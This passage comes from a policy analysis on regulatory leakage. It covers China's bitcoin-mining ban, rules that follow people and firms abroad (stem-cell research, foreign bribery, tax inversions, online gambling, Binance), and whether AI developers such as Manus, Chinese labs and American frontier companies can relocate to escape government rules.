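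The ban saved China a lot of energy in 2021, but the savings have shrunk since. That may matter less than the hashrate suggests, because some of today's mines use electricity that local grids had no other buyer for. The ban probably helped China meet its own emissions targets, at least initially, but there is no good evidence that it helped the climate.

### Why China couldn't use its market

China couldn't use access to its market as leverage over miners because they didn't need Chinese customers. L, the profit a firm loses by giving up the home market, was close to zero. China also prohibited crypto trading, so it had no legal market left to withhold.

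A country that does allow trading would also struggle to refuse coins from badly run mines. Bitcoins don't pass through customs, and a coin from a coal-powered mine is identical to one from a hydroelectric mine. Mining pools combine the work of miners in many countries before paying them, so a buyer can't easily trace a coin to a particular site. Steel, by contrast, arrives at a port with a named producer, so the EU can ask a foreign steelworks for its emissions figures.

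China could have restricted exports or domestic sales of mining machines. Three manufacturers, Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan, supply more than 99 percent of the world's machines, and Bitmain alone supplies 82 percent. But Canaan says that developing, making and selling the machines are all still legal in China. An export ban would have slowed mining in Kazakhstan and Texas but hurt a successful Chinese industry. Ending domestic sales would have done more to support the mining ban, because covert miners need replacement machines.

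### How AI chips differ from mining machines

Like bitcoin miners, AI companies run large numbers of specialised chips that use a lot of electricity, and some mining companies are converting their sites to AI. But AI chips are harder to relocate than mining machines, especially when a developer is using them to train a large model, which helps governments enforce rules.

| | Bitcoin mining machines | Chips for training large AI models |
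|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Each works alone, in a warehouse or a shipping container | Thousands must work together in a purpose-built data centre |
| Power | The main running cost, and miners can switch off within moments | A heavy, steady load, but the chips themselves usually cost far more |
| Suppliers | Three manufacturers, all with production in China | Mostly American designers, with Taiwan's TSMC making most of the advanced chips |
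| Network | An ordinary internet connection | Very fast links between chips |

The most important difference between bitcoin mining and AI training is probably that training needs fast networks. Mining machines don't have to exchange results, so a miner can split 10,000 of them between 50 sheds and lose almost no output. Chips training a large model share results constantly, and slow connections leave them idle. Hiding a large training run in scattered sheds would therefore be much harder than hiding a mine. Running a finished model is easier to spread out, because a small group of chips can answer each user's request.

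The price of electricity also matters less to AI developers than to miners when they choose a location. A developer that has spent billions of dollars on chips can afford to pay more for power, and will care more about reliable supply, fast construction and whether the government might seize the equipment. Luxor's chief operating officer, Ethan Vera, told Philpot that miners can power down in an instant when electricity is scarce, which the AI facilities replacing them can't yet do. A large AI data centre could therefore strain the grid of a country like Kazakhstan even more than a mine of the same size.

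Because AI chips come from only a few suppliers, the United States and its allies can restrict access to them, much as China could have restricted access to mining machines but chose not to. But an AI developer can rent computers that are already abroad instead of moving chips there, as Chinese companies have done in Southeast Asia. Miners can also rent machines abroad, but an AI developer gets back a trained model, which it can copy and use at home.

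## When have rules followed people and online services abroad?

China's ban on cryptocurrency mining applied only inside China, so a company could largely escape it by shipping its machines to Texas. Other states have made rules that also apply abroad. Germany made it risky for its scientists to help foreign colleagues with stem-cell research, the United States punishes its companies for paying bribes overseas, and Britain requires betting sites in Gibraltar to hold a British licence. Such rules have worked well where the state had power over the offender's money or customers, but much less well where the host country allowed the activity and the offender needed nothing from home.

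### The legal basis for punishing citizens abroad

A country's research law usually does not apply to its scientists when they work abroad. *Undertaking Research in Other Countries* gives the example of an Australian scientist who wants to clone a human embryo and take stem cells from it, which Australia forbids and Britain allows. If the scientist does the work in Britain and follows British law, they break no Australian law.

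Australia could change that. Under the nationality principle, international law lets a state regulate what its citizens do anywhere in the world, but generally doesn't require it to (Cohen 2012, *Circumvention Tourism*). The United States uses the principle to imprison Americans who travel abroad to buy sex from children and, more recently, to limit Americans' dealings with Chinese AI companies.

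Some countries have also applied their bans on fertility treatments to citizens who go abroad. In 2010 Turkey extended its ban on donor sperm and eggs to Turks treated abroad, with a penalty of up to three years in prison. Italy extended its surrogacy ban to Italians abroad in October 2024, according to *20 Years Since the Enactment of Italian Law No. 40/2004*. But these are exceptions, and when Cohen wrote, the vast majority of countries had done nothing to stop their citizens from travelling for fertility treatments banned at home.

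### When should a state punish travel?

Cohen, a Harvard law professor, assumes that a ban is justified at home and asks whether it should also cover citizens who travel to avoid it. He imagines two Americans, Ben and John, visiting Murder Island, a country where murder is legal. Ben stabs John to death there. Almost everyone would want the United States to punish Ben, so a state need not always defer to the law of the place where something happened.

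Ben benefits from American citizenship while he is abroad, including through diplomatic protection, and he could have renounced his citizenship if he found its duties too heavy. John is also American, and letting Ben off would deprive John of his own country's protection. Fairness is another argument for applying a ban abroad, since a ban that stops at the border binds only people who can't afford to travel.

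The weakest part of this argument is the claim that Ben could have renounced his citizenship. Seth Kreimer, a legal scholar writing about travel between American states, doubted that a poor woman consents to Mississippi's laws just because she doesn't abandon her family and job to escape them. Cohen replies that Kreimer's objection would also undermine the state's authority over people at home, because they can't easily leave either. That seems right, but then the argument rests more on what citizens owe each other than on anything they have agreed to.

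Cohen concludes that a state should extend a ban abroad when the ban exists to prevent serious bodily harm, the offender and the victim are both citizens, and the victim hasn't consented. The case is weaker when the state is protecting consenting adults from themselves, so Cohen's argument would give only modest support for punishing Americans who buy unapproved stem-cell injections at offshore clinics.

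Even a strong case for extending a ban abroad has exceptions. The host country might retaliate, for example by refusing to help catch terrorists. Allowing travel can also protect a ban by reducing the pressure to repeal it at home. Suppose that 100 Americans a year die on Murder Island, but that extending the ban would make rich Americans lobby to legalise murder at home, where 1,000 a year would then die. Anyone who cares mainly about the number of deaths should oppose extending the ban. New York may be a real example. Until 1967 it granted divorces only for adultery, but it recognised Mexican divorces, so influential people had less reason to demand reform.

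Whether a safety valve exists is a question of fact, and Cohen admits it is very hard to answer in advance. *The Flaw in Formalist Accounts of Circumvention Tourism* (2022) criticises Cohen and two other scholars for trying to settle in principle which kinds of travel a state should punish.

Cohen argues for extending crimes that already exist at home to conduct abroad. His rule is hard to apply to dangerous pathogen research because the American limits on gain-of-function research are mostly conditions on public money, not criminal laws. The research otherwise seems to fit his rule, since the victims of an escaped virus never consented to the risk.

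Cohen also warns that his conclusions may not apply to business regulation, where a rule that follows companies abroad can put them at a disadvantage against foreign competitors.

### Germany's Stem Cell Act

Germany's Embryo Protection Act has banned the creation of embryonic stem cells since 1991, but it didn't mention importing them. In 2000 the researcher Oliver Brüstle applied to the German Research Foundation, the country's main research funder, for a grant for a project that needed imported cells. Politicians asked the foundation to wait while parliament decided what to do.

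Germany's parliament responded with the Stem Cell Act of 2002. Taupitz explains in *The German Stem Cell Act* that scientists could import and use the cells only with a permit, and only for important research that had no good alternative. A foreign laboratory also had to have produced the cells before 1 January 2002. Anyone who imported or used cells without a permit faced up to three years in prison.

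The cut-off date was supposed to protect embryos abroad. If Germans couldn't use new cells, no foreign laboratory would destroy an embryo to supply them. Taupitz doubts that the date achieved much, because scientists worldwide wanted the cells and could keep using existing lines for years. German demand was probably too small to affect how many embryos were destroyed.

The Act was much less clear about work abroad. Its scope clause, in the Bundestag's English text, covered the "importation and utilization" of the cells without specifying where. Under general German criminal law, a person in Germany who helps with an act abroad can be guilty of a crime even if the act is legal there. Someone who divides a project with a foreign partner may also be criminally liable for the partner's share. A scientist in Munich who planned experiments with a team in London could therefore have committed a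 crime if the team used cells from 2004, although nobody in London had broken the law.

University scientists faced an additional risk because German law can treat them as public officials, and it holds officials to stricter rules abroad. Lawyers disagreed about how far scientists' liability extended. Taupitz thought that the Act covered only the use of cells in Germany, but that close collaboration could still lead to prosecution.

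Stafford reported in *Germany drafts stem cell plan* that a study for the German Research Foundation had warned scientists against working with foreign colleagues who were producing new cells. In another article, Stafford cited officials and legal experts who said that even giving advice might be a crime, and that a German who wanted to create new cell lines might have no legal option except to leave the country. The law was thus partly territorial, since much of the risk came from what people did while in Germany, and helping a colleague by telephone could be riskier than emigrating.

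In 2006 the German Research Foundation said it knew of scientists who had avoided the field or left it, and that Germans had published almost nothing in it. Scientists feared prosecution, but the permitted cells were also old and often of poor quality, and the field had a bad reputation in Germany. Taupitz describes the legal risk at length but mentions no prosecution, so the law probably deterred scientists mostly through the threat of prosecution rather than through actual cases.

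In 2008 parliament had five proposals to consider, ranging from a complete ban to dropping both the cut-off date and the criminal penalties. On 11 April it voted by 346 to 228 for a compromise that moved the cut-off date to 1 May 2007 and limited the Stem Cell Act to imports and to cells located in Germany. According to the bill (Bundestag, 2008), the supply of usable cells was shrinking and scientists didn't know which collaborations were legal. Under the new wording, a scientist in Germany could join a foreign project that used newer cells without breaking the Act.

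The change was narrower than it sounds, because the Embryo Protection Act still punishes anyone in Germany who encourages or helps foreign colleagues to destroy embryos. Parliament also moved the date only once. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Stammzellgesetz* (2002), which reproduces the statute as amended in 2017, still has the 2007 date. This was a mild case of erosion, and the pressure for it came mainly from scientists who had stayed in Germany and felt isolated.

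### Bribes paid abroad

In the 1970s more than 400 American companies admitted making questionable payments abroad, totaling over $300 million. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which makes it a crime for American citizens, residents and companies to bribe foreign officials to win business. The law also covers foreign companies that list their shares in the United States, so it applies partly by nationality and partly as a condition of access to American investors.

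American companies complained that they would lose contracts to competitors who could still pay bribes. This was a reasonable worry, since Germany and several other countries let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes. In a 1981 survey by Congress's audit office, more than 30 percent of the responding companies with foreign business said the law had cost them some of it, though companies that wanted a weaker law had a reason to report losses.

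Independent evidence on lost business is mixed. The economist James Hines found in 1995 that American business activity had fallen after 1977 in countries where bribery was common. Shang-Jin Wei, another economist, compared investors from different countries in the early 1990s and found that corruption deterred Americans no more than others. Hines may have picked up other changes after 1977, and Wei studied a period when the United States brought only a few bribery cases a year. American companies probably lost some contracts because of the law, but nobody has a reliable figure.

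In 1988 Congress kept the law but softened parts of it, and asked the president to get other rich countries to adopt similar rules. In 1997 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and several other countries signed a convention against foreign bribery. It requires each country to make such bribery a crime and to let experts from other members review its enforcement. More than 40 countries have joined. The convention reduces C in the decision rule, because a company saves little by moving to a country that enforces the same ban.

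The American authorities have also enforced the rule against foreign companies. In 2008 the German engineering company Siemens agreed to pay $800 million to the American authorities and about as much to the German authorities over bribes in many countries. The United States had jurisdiction because Siemens had listed its shares in New York. Germany could also prosecute because it had made foreign bribery a crime.

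Many countries have changed their laws but not enforced them much. In 2022 the campaign group Transparency International rated only two of 47 exporting countries, the United States and Switzerland, as active enforcers. In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the American law, reviving the old complaint that it put the country's companies at a disadvantage. The Justice Department resumed enforcement in June with narrower guidelines that direct prosecutors to consider whether a bribe took business from American competitors. American enforcement had weakened, even though companies had seldom, if ever, left the United States to be free to pay bribes.

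### Companies that change nationality

A company can often change nationality with paperwork and a shareholder vote, while a person who renounces a citizenship usually needs another one first and may have to leave home. American tax law treats a company as American if it is incorporated in the United States, wherever its managers and factories are. Until 2018, such companies owed up to 35 percent tax on their worldwide profits, although they could defer tax on most foreign profits until they brought the money home.

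In a tax inversion, an American company becomes a subsidiary of a new foreign parent company. Its headquarters, staff and customers can stay where they are. Several large companies moved their legal seats to Bermuda or the Cayman Islands this way around 2000.

Congress acted against these moves in 2004. American law now keeps taxing the company as American if its old shareholders own at least 80 percent of the new parent and it does little real business in its new country. Suppose an American company worth $10 billion combines with a foreign one worth $2 billion under a new foreign parent, which does little business in its new country, and all the shareholders swap their shares for shares in the parent. The American company's shareholders then own 10/12 of the parent, or 83 percent, so the parent is taxed as an American company. If the foreign company is worth $3 billion instead, they own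 77 percent and the parent is taxed as foreign, although some milder penalties apply.

The 2004 law therefore stopped most moves that existed only on paper, but it gave companies a reason to look for larger foreign partners. In 2015 the medical-device maker Medtronic became an Irish company by buying Covidien, which was based in Ireland, but kept its main offices in Minnesota. The Treasury tightened the rules several times. In April 2016 it began to ignore some of a foreign partner's recent American acquisitions when measuring the partner's size, and within two days the drug companies Pfizer and Allergan abandoned a merger worth about $160 billion.

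Large inversions have been rare since then. The 2016 rule clearly stopped at least one, but companies also had much less to gain from inverting after Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent in 2017 and stopped taxing most dividends from foreign subsidiaries. The United States protected its tax base by lowering corporate taxes as well as by making it harder for companies to leave.

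How well a nationality rule binds companies depends on how it defines nationality. If the definition looks only at where a company is chartered, the company can escape the rule by getting a new charter in another country. A test based on where the owners, managers or staff are is harder to avoid, because the company would have to move people it depends on.

### Online gambling in Britain

A state can also regulate foreigners for conduct abroad that has effects at home. Cohen notes that the United States has long applied its competition law to foreign companies whose conduct abroad raised prices for Americans. This principle obviously suits online services, since a company can serve a country's consumers without staff or equipment there.

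Britain at first chose a territorial test instead. Under the Gambling Act 2005, an online operator needed a British licence only if some of its gambling equipment was in Great Britain, according to the notes to the *Gambling (Licensing and Advertising) Act 2014*. A bookmaker with all its servers in Gibraltar needed no British licence, even if all its customers lived in Britain. Britain relied on regulators in European countries, Gibraltar and a "white list" of other approved places, and treated white-list licences as if they were British, according to Taylor Wessing's *Gambling*.

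Tax gave operators a strong reason to leave. Britain charged 15 percent of gross profits (stakes minus winnings), while Gibraltar charged about 1 percent and capped the bill at £425,000 a year. William Hill and Ladbrokes, two of the largest British bookmakers, moved their online betting to Gibraltar in 2009, and the betting exchange Betfair followed in 2011. The licensing rule probably mattered mainly because it let the companies keep serving British customers after they moved.

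The Department for Culture, Media and Sport objected in its *Draft Gambling (Licensing & Advertising) Bill* that overseas operators were not necessarily paying their fair share towards regulation or the treatment of problem gambling. These operators also had no duty to tell the British regulator, the Gambling Commission, about suspicious betting patterns, which can be a sign of match-fixing.

The 2014 Act made licensing depend on where the customer is, rather than where the equipment is. An operator now needs a British licence if people use its service in Great Britain and it knows, or should know, that they do or probably will. Without the words "should know", a site could avoid the requirement by not asking where its customers live. Operating without a licence is a crime, according to the notes to the *Gambling (Licensing and Advertising) Act 2014*.

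Gibraltar's operators challenged the change in court. Fieldfisher, a law firm, reported that the challenge delayed the start by a month, to 1 November 2014, but the High Court then rejected it. A matching tax change followed in December. The table shows how the two changes affected an operator in Gibraltar with £100 million a year in gross profits from British customers.

| | Before November 2014 | From December 2014 |
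|---|---|---|
| British licence | Not needed | Needed |
| British gambling tax | None | £15 million |
| Gibraltar gambling tax | At most £425,000 | At most £425,000 |
| Suspicious bets | No duty to tell the British regulator | Must report them |

Most of the large operators took British licences and kept their offices in Gibraltar. Britain regained control over how they treated British customers and recovered most of the tax, but it did not get the jobs back. It has since raised the tax on online casino games to 21 percent, and in 2025 it announced an increase to 40 percent from April 2026. Under the old system, operators could have avoided such a rate by moving their servers.

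The customer-based rule is weakest against sites that never apply for a licence. The Gambling Commission can't inspect an office in Curaçao, but it can ask banks and payment companies to stop handling a site's money and search engines to stop listing it. This makes illegal sites harder to find and use, although customers can still use some by paying in cryptocurrency. Higher taxes and stricter rules for licensed sites also give gamblers more reason to look for unlicensed ones, a form of leakage that can happen without any company moving.

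### Binance and its American customers

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, went further than the bookmakers by claiming to have no headquarters. Its main company was registered in the Cayman Islands, according to Shearman's *Historic Penalties For Cryptocurrency Exchange’s AML-Related Violations* (2023). But Binance had many American customers, and American law requires a foreign business that moves money for Americans to register and take steps against money laundering.

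In 2019 Binance opened a separate exchange for Americans and said it would keep them off the main one. According to American prosecutors, it then helped some of its biggest American customers hide where they were. It also matched Americans with users in Iran for trades worth at least $898 million, violating American sanctions.

Binance pleaded guilty on 21 November 2023 to breaking sanctions and to offences related to its money laundering controls and failure to register, according to the IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023). It agreed to pay a $1.8 billion fine and forfeit another $2.5 billion. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Changpeng Zhao* describes a deliberate effort to profit from the American market without following American law. Having no headquarters did not protect Binance, because its legal duties depended on where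 its customers were.

Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty to a related charge and resigned as chief executive. He is a Canadian citizen and was living in the United Arab Emirates, which had no extradition treaty with the United States, according to The Peak's *C ya, CZ*. He still flew to Seattle to appear in court. His reasons aren't fully public, but a long fight with American prosecutors could have driven away the banks and business partners the company relied on, and would have made it dangerous for him to travel.

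Zhao served a four-month sentence in 2024, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. The pardon shows that the penalty in the decision rule, F, also depends on politics in the country that imposes it, because a founder who expects a pardon has less to fear from the law, even if the prosecutors are good.

### Evidence, extradition and money

Like laboratory inspectors, police normally need permission to search a building in another country. The United States has treaties with many countries for sharing evidence. Even with these treaties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2016), joint searches and interrogations that involve Americans must respect their constitutional rights, and testimony taken abroad can be used in an American trial only within limits.

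Extradition is harder still for activities that move abroad to avoid regulation. Many treaties require dual criminality, meaning the act must be a crime in both countries. A company that moves to escape a ban will usually choose a country without one, so the host has no crime to extradite anyone for. British police would have had little reason to help Germany prosecute a stem-cell project that was legal in London. The OECD convention largely removed this problem for foreign bribery by getting dozens of countries to make it a crime. Newer American extradition treaties also make dual criminality less of an obstacle, but they can't make a foreign government willing to help.

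A state often doesn't need extradition if the offender has money or business within its reach. Siemens wanted to keep its access to American investors and government contracts, and the Gibraltar bookmakers wanted British customers. Binance depended on banks that couldn't risk losing access to dollars. In each case the company had more to lose by ignoring the rule than by paying, even though much of its business was elsewhere.

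A country can more easily enforce its rules on people abroad if they plan to come home. The German scientists had jobs, grants and families in Germany, so the possibility of prosecution alone made some of them give up a field of research. A scientist who has emigrated permanently is much harder to threaten, especially if they have a new passport and a local employer.

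## Have AI companies moved to escape rules, and can governments stop them?

A few AI companies have moved abroad, or sent their computing abroad, to get round export controls and limits on investment. No developer of frontier models, the most capable of their time, is publicly known to have moved because of a safety law. Governments have been quite good at stopping moves they dislike. China undid the sale of the start-up Manus to Meta after Manus left for Singapore. An American president could probably stop a frontier developer from leaving the United States, but it is much less certain that a president would do so to protect a safety rule.

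### Why Manus left Beijing

Manus is an AI agent, a program that can plan and carry out tasks such as market research or coding with little supervision. Engineers at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing start-up, built the early version. According to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, a sister company had existed in Singapore since around 2023, before Manus launched in March 2025. In spring 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the business. A few months later Manus moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore, and by December it had 105 employees across Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

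On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed the price, which most reports put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. According to Fortune (2025), Meta promised that Manus would no longer have any Chinese owners or operate in China.

*China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) points to two sets of American rules that could explain Manus's move to Singapore. The first restricts exports of advanced chips, including to companies that are headquartered in China but operate elsewhere. The second, a Treasury rule in force since January 2025, bars Americans from funding a Chinese company's development of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and requires them to report investments in models above 10²³. This rule applies to investors because they are American, wherever they invest. The Treasury reportedly looked into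 Benchmark's investment in Manus, which was made before the move.

Moving abroad would have helped Manus less than it seems, because the Treasury also treats a company as Chinese if Chinese citizens or companies own at least half of it. Manus also ran largely on other developers' models, so the investment rule may not have covered it even in Beijing. According to Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, it had ordinary commercial reasons to move too, since it was turning towards customers outside China. Nothing suggests that it was trying to escape a safety rule.

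### How China reached a company in Singapore

In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would check the deal against its rules on technology exports, data transfers and outbound investment, among others. In March officials summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials then told the pair they couldn't leave China, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters was unable to verify (Kaur 2026, *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country*). The Wall Street Journal described this as guidance rather than a formal ban, and the commerce ministry said it knew nothing about it, according to Chambers. The founders were living in Singapore (Bloomberg 2026, *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says*), so attending the meeting put them under the authority of the Chinese police.

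On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the companies to unwind it. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

Lawyers have therefore had to reconstruct the legal argument. China reviews foreign investment for national security risks, and its law covers investment in China made "directly or indirectly". The order prohibited the purchase of the Manus "project" and named no company. Chambers infers that officials saw the product, the team and the technology as one continuous project that had begun in China. On that view, Meta had invested indirectly in a Chinese project by buying a Singaporean company. Manus had already dissolved its original Chinese company, according to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision*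 (2026), but this did not prevent the order.

This basis for territorial jurisdiction is unusual because it depends on where the company's engineers wrote the first version, which the company can't change by moving its staff and registration.

China could have used other laws, but they suited its purpose less well. O'Melveny explains that China's rules on technology exports and data transfers don't let officials reverse a change of ownership. A competition review would have been slow, and the regulator would have had to publish its reasons. The security review was faster and didn't require published reasons, and the law allows no appeal against the result.

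The legal argument mattered largely because Meta and Manus couldn't ignore it. Manus's founders were in China, and several of its investors, including Tencent, were Chinese companies that could hardly defy the government. Meta was also exposed, because although its apps are blocked in China, advertisers based there provided about a tenth of its revenue in 2024. It isn't publicly known which of these pressures mattered most. Meta maintained throughout that the deal was legal.

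### What China got back

Meta had promised to remove Manus's Chinese owners, but in August some of Manus's earlier investors bought the company back from Meta for $2 billion. The Chinese company Tencent took over the stake formerly held by Benchmark, an American investor, and became the largest shareholder, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). Reuters journalists Chen and Woo reported that Manus would delete some of the user data generated since the sale. By early September Manus was operating independently under its founders again, according to Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026).

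The reversal was incomplete in other ways. China recovered control over who owned Manus much more fully than it recovered the company's people and knowledge. When the order came, Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team, and Meta couldn't easily unlearn whatever they had shared. Manus may not have returned to China either. In June it was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026), but Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *Tencent Eyes Largest Individual Stake in Manus* described a plan to keep the company in Singapore.

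China has since made a similar departure harder. Regulations in force since 1 July 2026 cover overseas investments by individuals who live in China and target the use of offshore companies to disguise a Chinese business, according to Morrison Foerster's *China's ODI Rules Just Changed* (2026). The Jerusalem Post describes them as the first comprehensive legal basis for forcing companies to unwind completed deals abroad. China has also restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies. In September it extended the restrictions to the spouses and children of people whose work it considers vital to state security, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

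Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, said the order did not ban AI companies from going abroad. But founders may well draw a different lesson, and Gordon suggests that some will set up overseas from the start, which would leave China no early work on its own territory to cite.

### Chinese models trained in Southeast Asia

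A developer can also keep its offices and staff at home and move only its computing abroad. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres to use Nvidia chips they couldn't import. The report relied on two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the practice, so it is credible but thinly documented. The companies have apparently done more of this since April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

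The arrangement seems to have been legal. American export controls apply mainly when a chip changes country or owner. They barred ByteDance from importing the best chips into China. They also barred it from buying them for its own data centre in Malaysia, because its headquarters is in China. But a Malaysian or Singaporean company could buy the same chips and sell ByteDance computing time on them. That company generally needed a licence only if it knew that a model trained on the chips would serve military intelligence or help develop weapons of mass destruction.

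The Biden administration had written a rule limiting how many advanced chips most countries could buy, including Malaysia and Singapore. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to apply export controls to remote access to chips, but it also needed the Senate's approval. Without such a law, the government has to rely on narrower tools, such as conditions in chip export licences.

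The most recent evidence is more about how companies could escape rules than about whether they have. In *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia's Regulatory Challenge*, Kam (2026) says regulators are likely to be concerned about the growing number of data centres Chinese companies have in Malaysia, and about their access to chips there. Kam also warns that Singaporean firms could unwittingly help Chinese companies obtain restricted chips and cloud services, and suggests that governments ask who really owns and controls an AI company before welcoming it.

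Alibaba and ByteDance trained models abroad to avoid a limit on chips. A developer could do the same to avoid a safety rule that applied only to training inside a country's borders. It would need a host with enough computing power, but its researchers could stay at home and copy the finished model back.

### Threats to leave over safety rules

OpenAI made the best-known threat to leave. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act, but would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he said that OpenAI had no plans to leave. It opened an office in Dublin instead, and in July 2025 it agreed to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. OpenAI was based in San Francisco, so carrying out the threat would have meant giving up a market rather than relocating.

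The EU softened parts of the Act before adopting it in 2024, but Altman's remark probably had little to do with it. OpenAI had been lobbying since 2022 against treating general-purpose systems as high-risk. In late 2023 the strongest pressure for lighter rules on these systems came from France, Germany and Italy, which wanted to protect European developers such as France's Mistral.

Something similar happened in California in 2024, when OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of the largest models, partly by warning that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected mainly that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky, but he also stressed how many leading AI companies California had. A year later he signed a milder law. This may be a case of erosion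 without leakage, where fear of companies leaving weakens the rules even though the companies stay, but the bill also had many other opponents.

Companies have more often kept a product out of a market than moved their operations. Meta, for example, withheld some models from the EU in 2024 because of uncertainty about the EU's privacy rules.

No AI company has relocated over a safety law, but this is only weak evidence that companies would stay under a stricter one. The current laws mostly require companies to assess, document and report risks, which costs very little compared with training a frontier model. Several also apply to anyone who serves the market, so a company that moved but kept its customers there would still have to comply. A law that prohibited a developer from training its next model would give it a much stronger reason to leave.

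### Could an American developer leave?

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that developers shouldn't be able to bargain with threats to relocate, because the president could easily stop them from leaving. It considers a company that wants to escape the American government's power altogether, and so would have to move its chips, money, models and staff abroad.

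The first obstacle to moving abroad is getting the chips out of the country. Sending a controlled chip to another country counts as an export even if its owner stays the same, so the president could tighten the controls to stop the company from shipping its hardware. Smuggling wouldn't help much, because smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, while a frontier developer would have to move millions under close government scrutiny.

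The second is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president block transactions involving foreign interests. He must first declare an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, but presidents have interpreted that phrase broadly and don't need Congress's approval. A company that left its chips behind would still have to pay foreign landlords, suppliers and banks. According to Redwood Research, the president could freeze those payments and stop the company from transferring its models. Anyone who helped, such as a cloud provider or a shipping firm, would also risk prosecution.

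The company could abandon everything and start again abroad, but Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which supply much of the industry's computing power, have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. Foreign chipmakers depend on American equipment and software, so the US government could pressure them not to supply the company. Large international banks would refuse its business for fear of losing access to the American market. These obstacles would make R in the decision rule enormous.

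Redwood Research also expects the president to use these powers. Both parties treat AI leadership as a matter of national security, and the sudden departure of a leading developer would cause an uproar. Stopping a company from leaving would be legally easier than nationalising it, because a president generally can't seize private property without Congress.

### Staff, allies and political will

Staff are the hardest part of a company for a government to keep in the country. Former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral in Paris, and the US government did not try to stop them. The United States does not limit AI researchers' travel as China does, though it can restrict what Americans do for foreign employers. Since 2022, Americans have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China. Researchers who emigrated would also have to leave their old employer's models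 and computers behind, so a few of them could strengthen a foreign competitor without recreating the company they left.

An allied government might welcome an American developer that moved there and resist American pressure to send it back. Redwood Research replies that the United States has pressured allies before, for example by making foreign banks disclose Americans' accounts and using sanctions to stop European companies from trading with Iran. That worked because Europeans needed American banks and customers, and an AI developer would also need American chips and investors. European start-ups raise far less venture capital than American ones. Still, such pressure gives allies a reason to depend less on the United States, and in a few years the chips a company owns today will matter less than where it can install new ones.

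The legal case also has a weakness, because IEEPA has an exception for information and informational materials. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on it to block President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A company could argue that the exception covers weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Political will could also change. The Trump administration has allowed some sales of advanced chips to China despite objections in Congress, which suggests that it is not firmly committed to keeping AI at home. Redwood Research answers that chip sales earn money for American companies, while a departing developer would take its profits with it. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on a prediction about what future presidents will want, which is much less certain than what the law lets them do.

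The argument is strongest against a sudden and complete departure, but few companies would need to leave that way. A developer that wanted to avoid one American rule on training could keep its headquarters in San Francisco and do the restricted work through a subsidiary in a foreign data centre. The president could use the same powers against that developer, but he might face no uproar pushing him to act. American companies already plan large data centres in the Gulf with his administration's support.

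### The June order and the threatened tax

Events since Redwood Research made its argument have mostly strengthened the legal side. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. One objection had been that export rules no longer specifically covered model weights, after the Trump administration dropped the Biden rule that did. The June order showed that the government could quickly use export controls against a finished model. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although an executive order in June disclaimed one.

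The order also gave American developers a new reason to leave. It prompted European interest in hosting them, but no frontier developer is known to have agreed to move. Moving its headquarters to Paris would do little to help a company whose models still ran in American data centres.

In November 2026 President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on data centres built abroad. Such a tax might discourage a gradual shift of computing abroad that export controls could miss. But the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Trump also couldn't easily rely on IEEPA, because the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that it doesn't authorise tariffs. Redwood Research argues that the ruling leaves intact the president's power to block transactions, so he may find it easier to prohibit a foreign data centre than to tax one. Even without legal force, the threat could influence companies that need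 the administration's goodwill for contracts and export licences.

### Would a president use these powers for safety?

The federal government, mostly the president, has the powers to stop a company from leaving the United States. California can pass an AI safety law, but it can't refuse an export licence or freeze a payment to a foreign bank. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so California could hardly count on him to stop a developer from leaving to escape such a law.

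A president who wants to keep AI companies at home for economic or military reasons may even prefer weaker safeguards. Redwood Research mentions that Anthropic faced threats of losing all defence contracts after it disputed the terms on which the Pentagon could use its models. If the argument about relocation is right, Anthropic could not credibly have threatened to move abroad.

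## Do current AI safety rules reach a model trained abroad?

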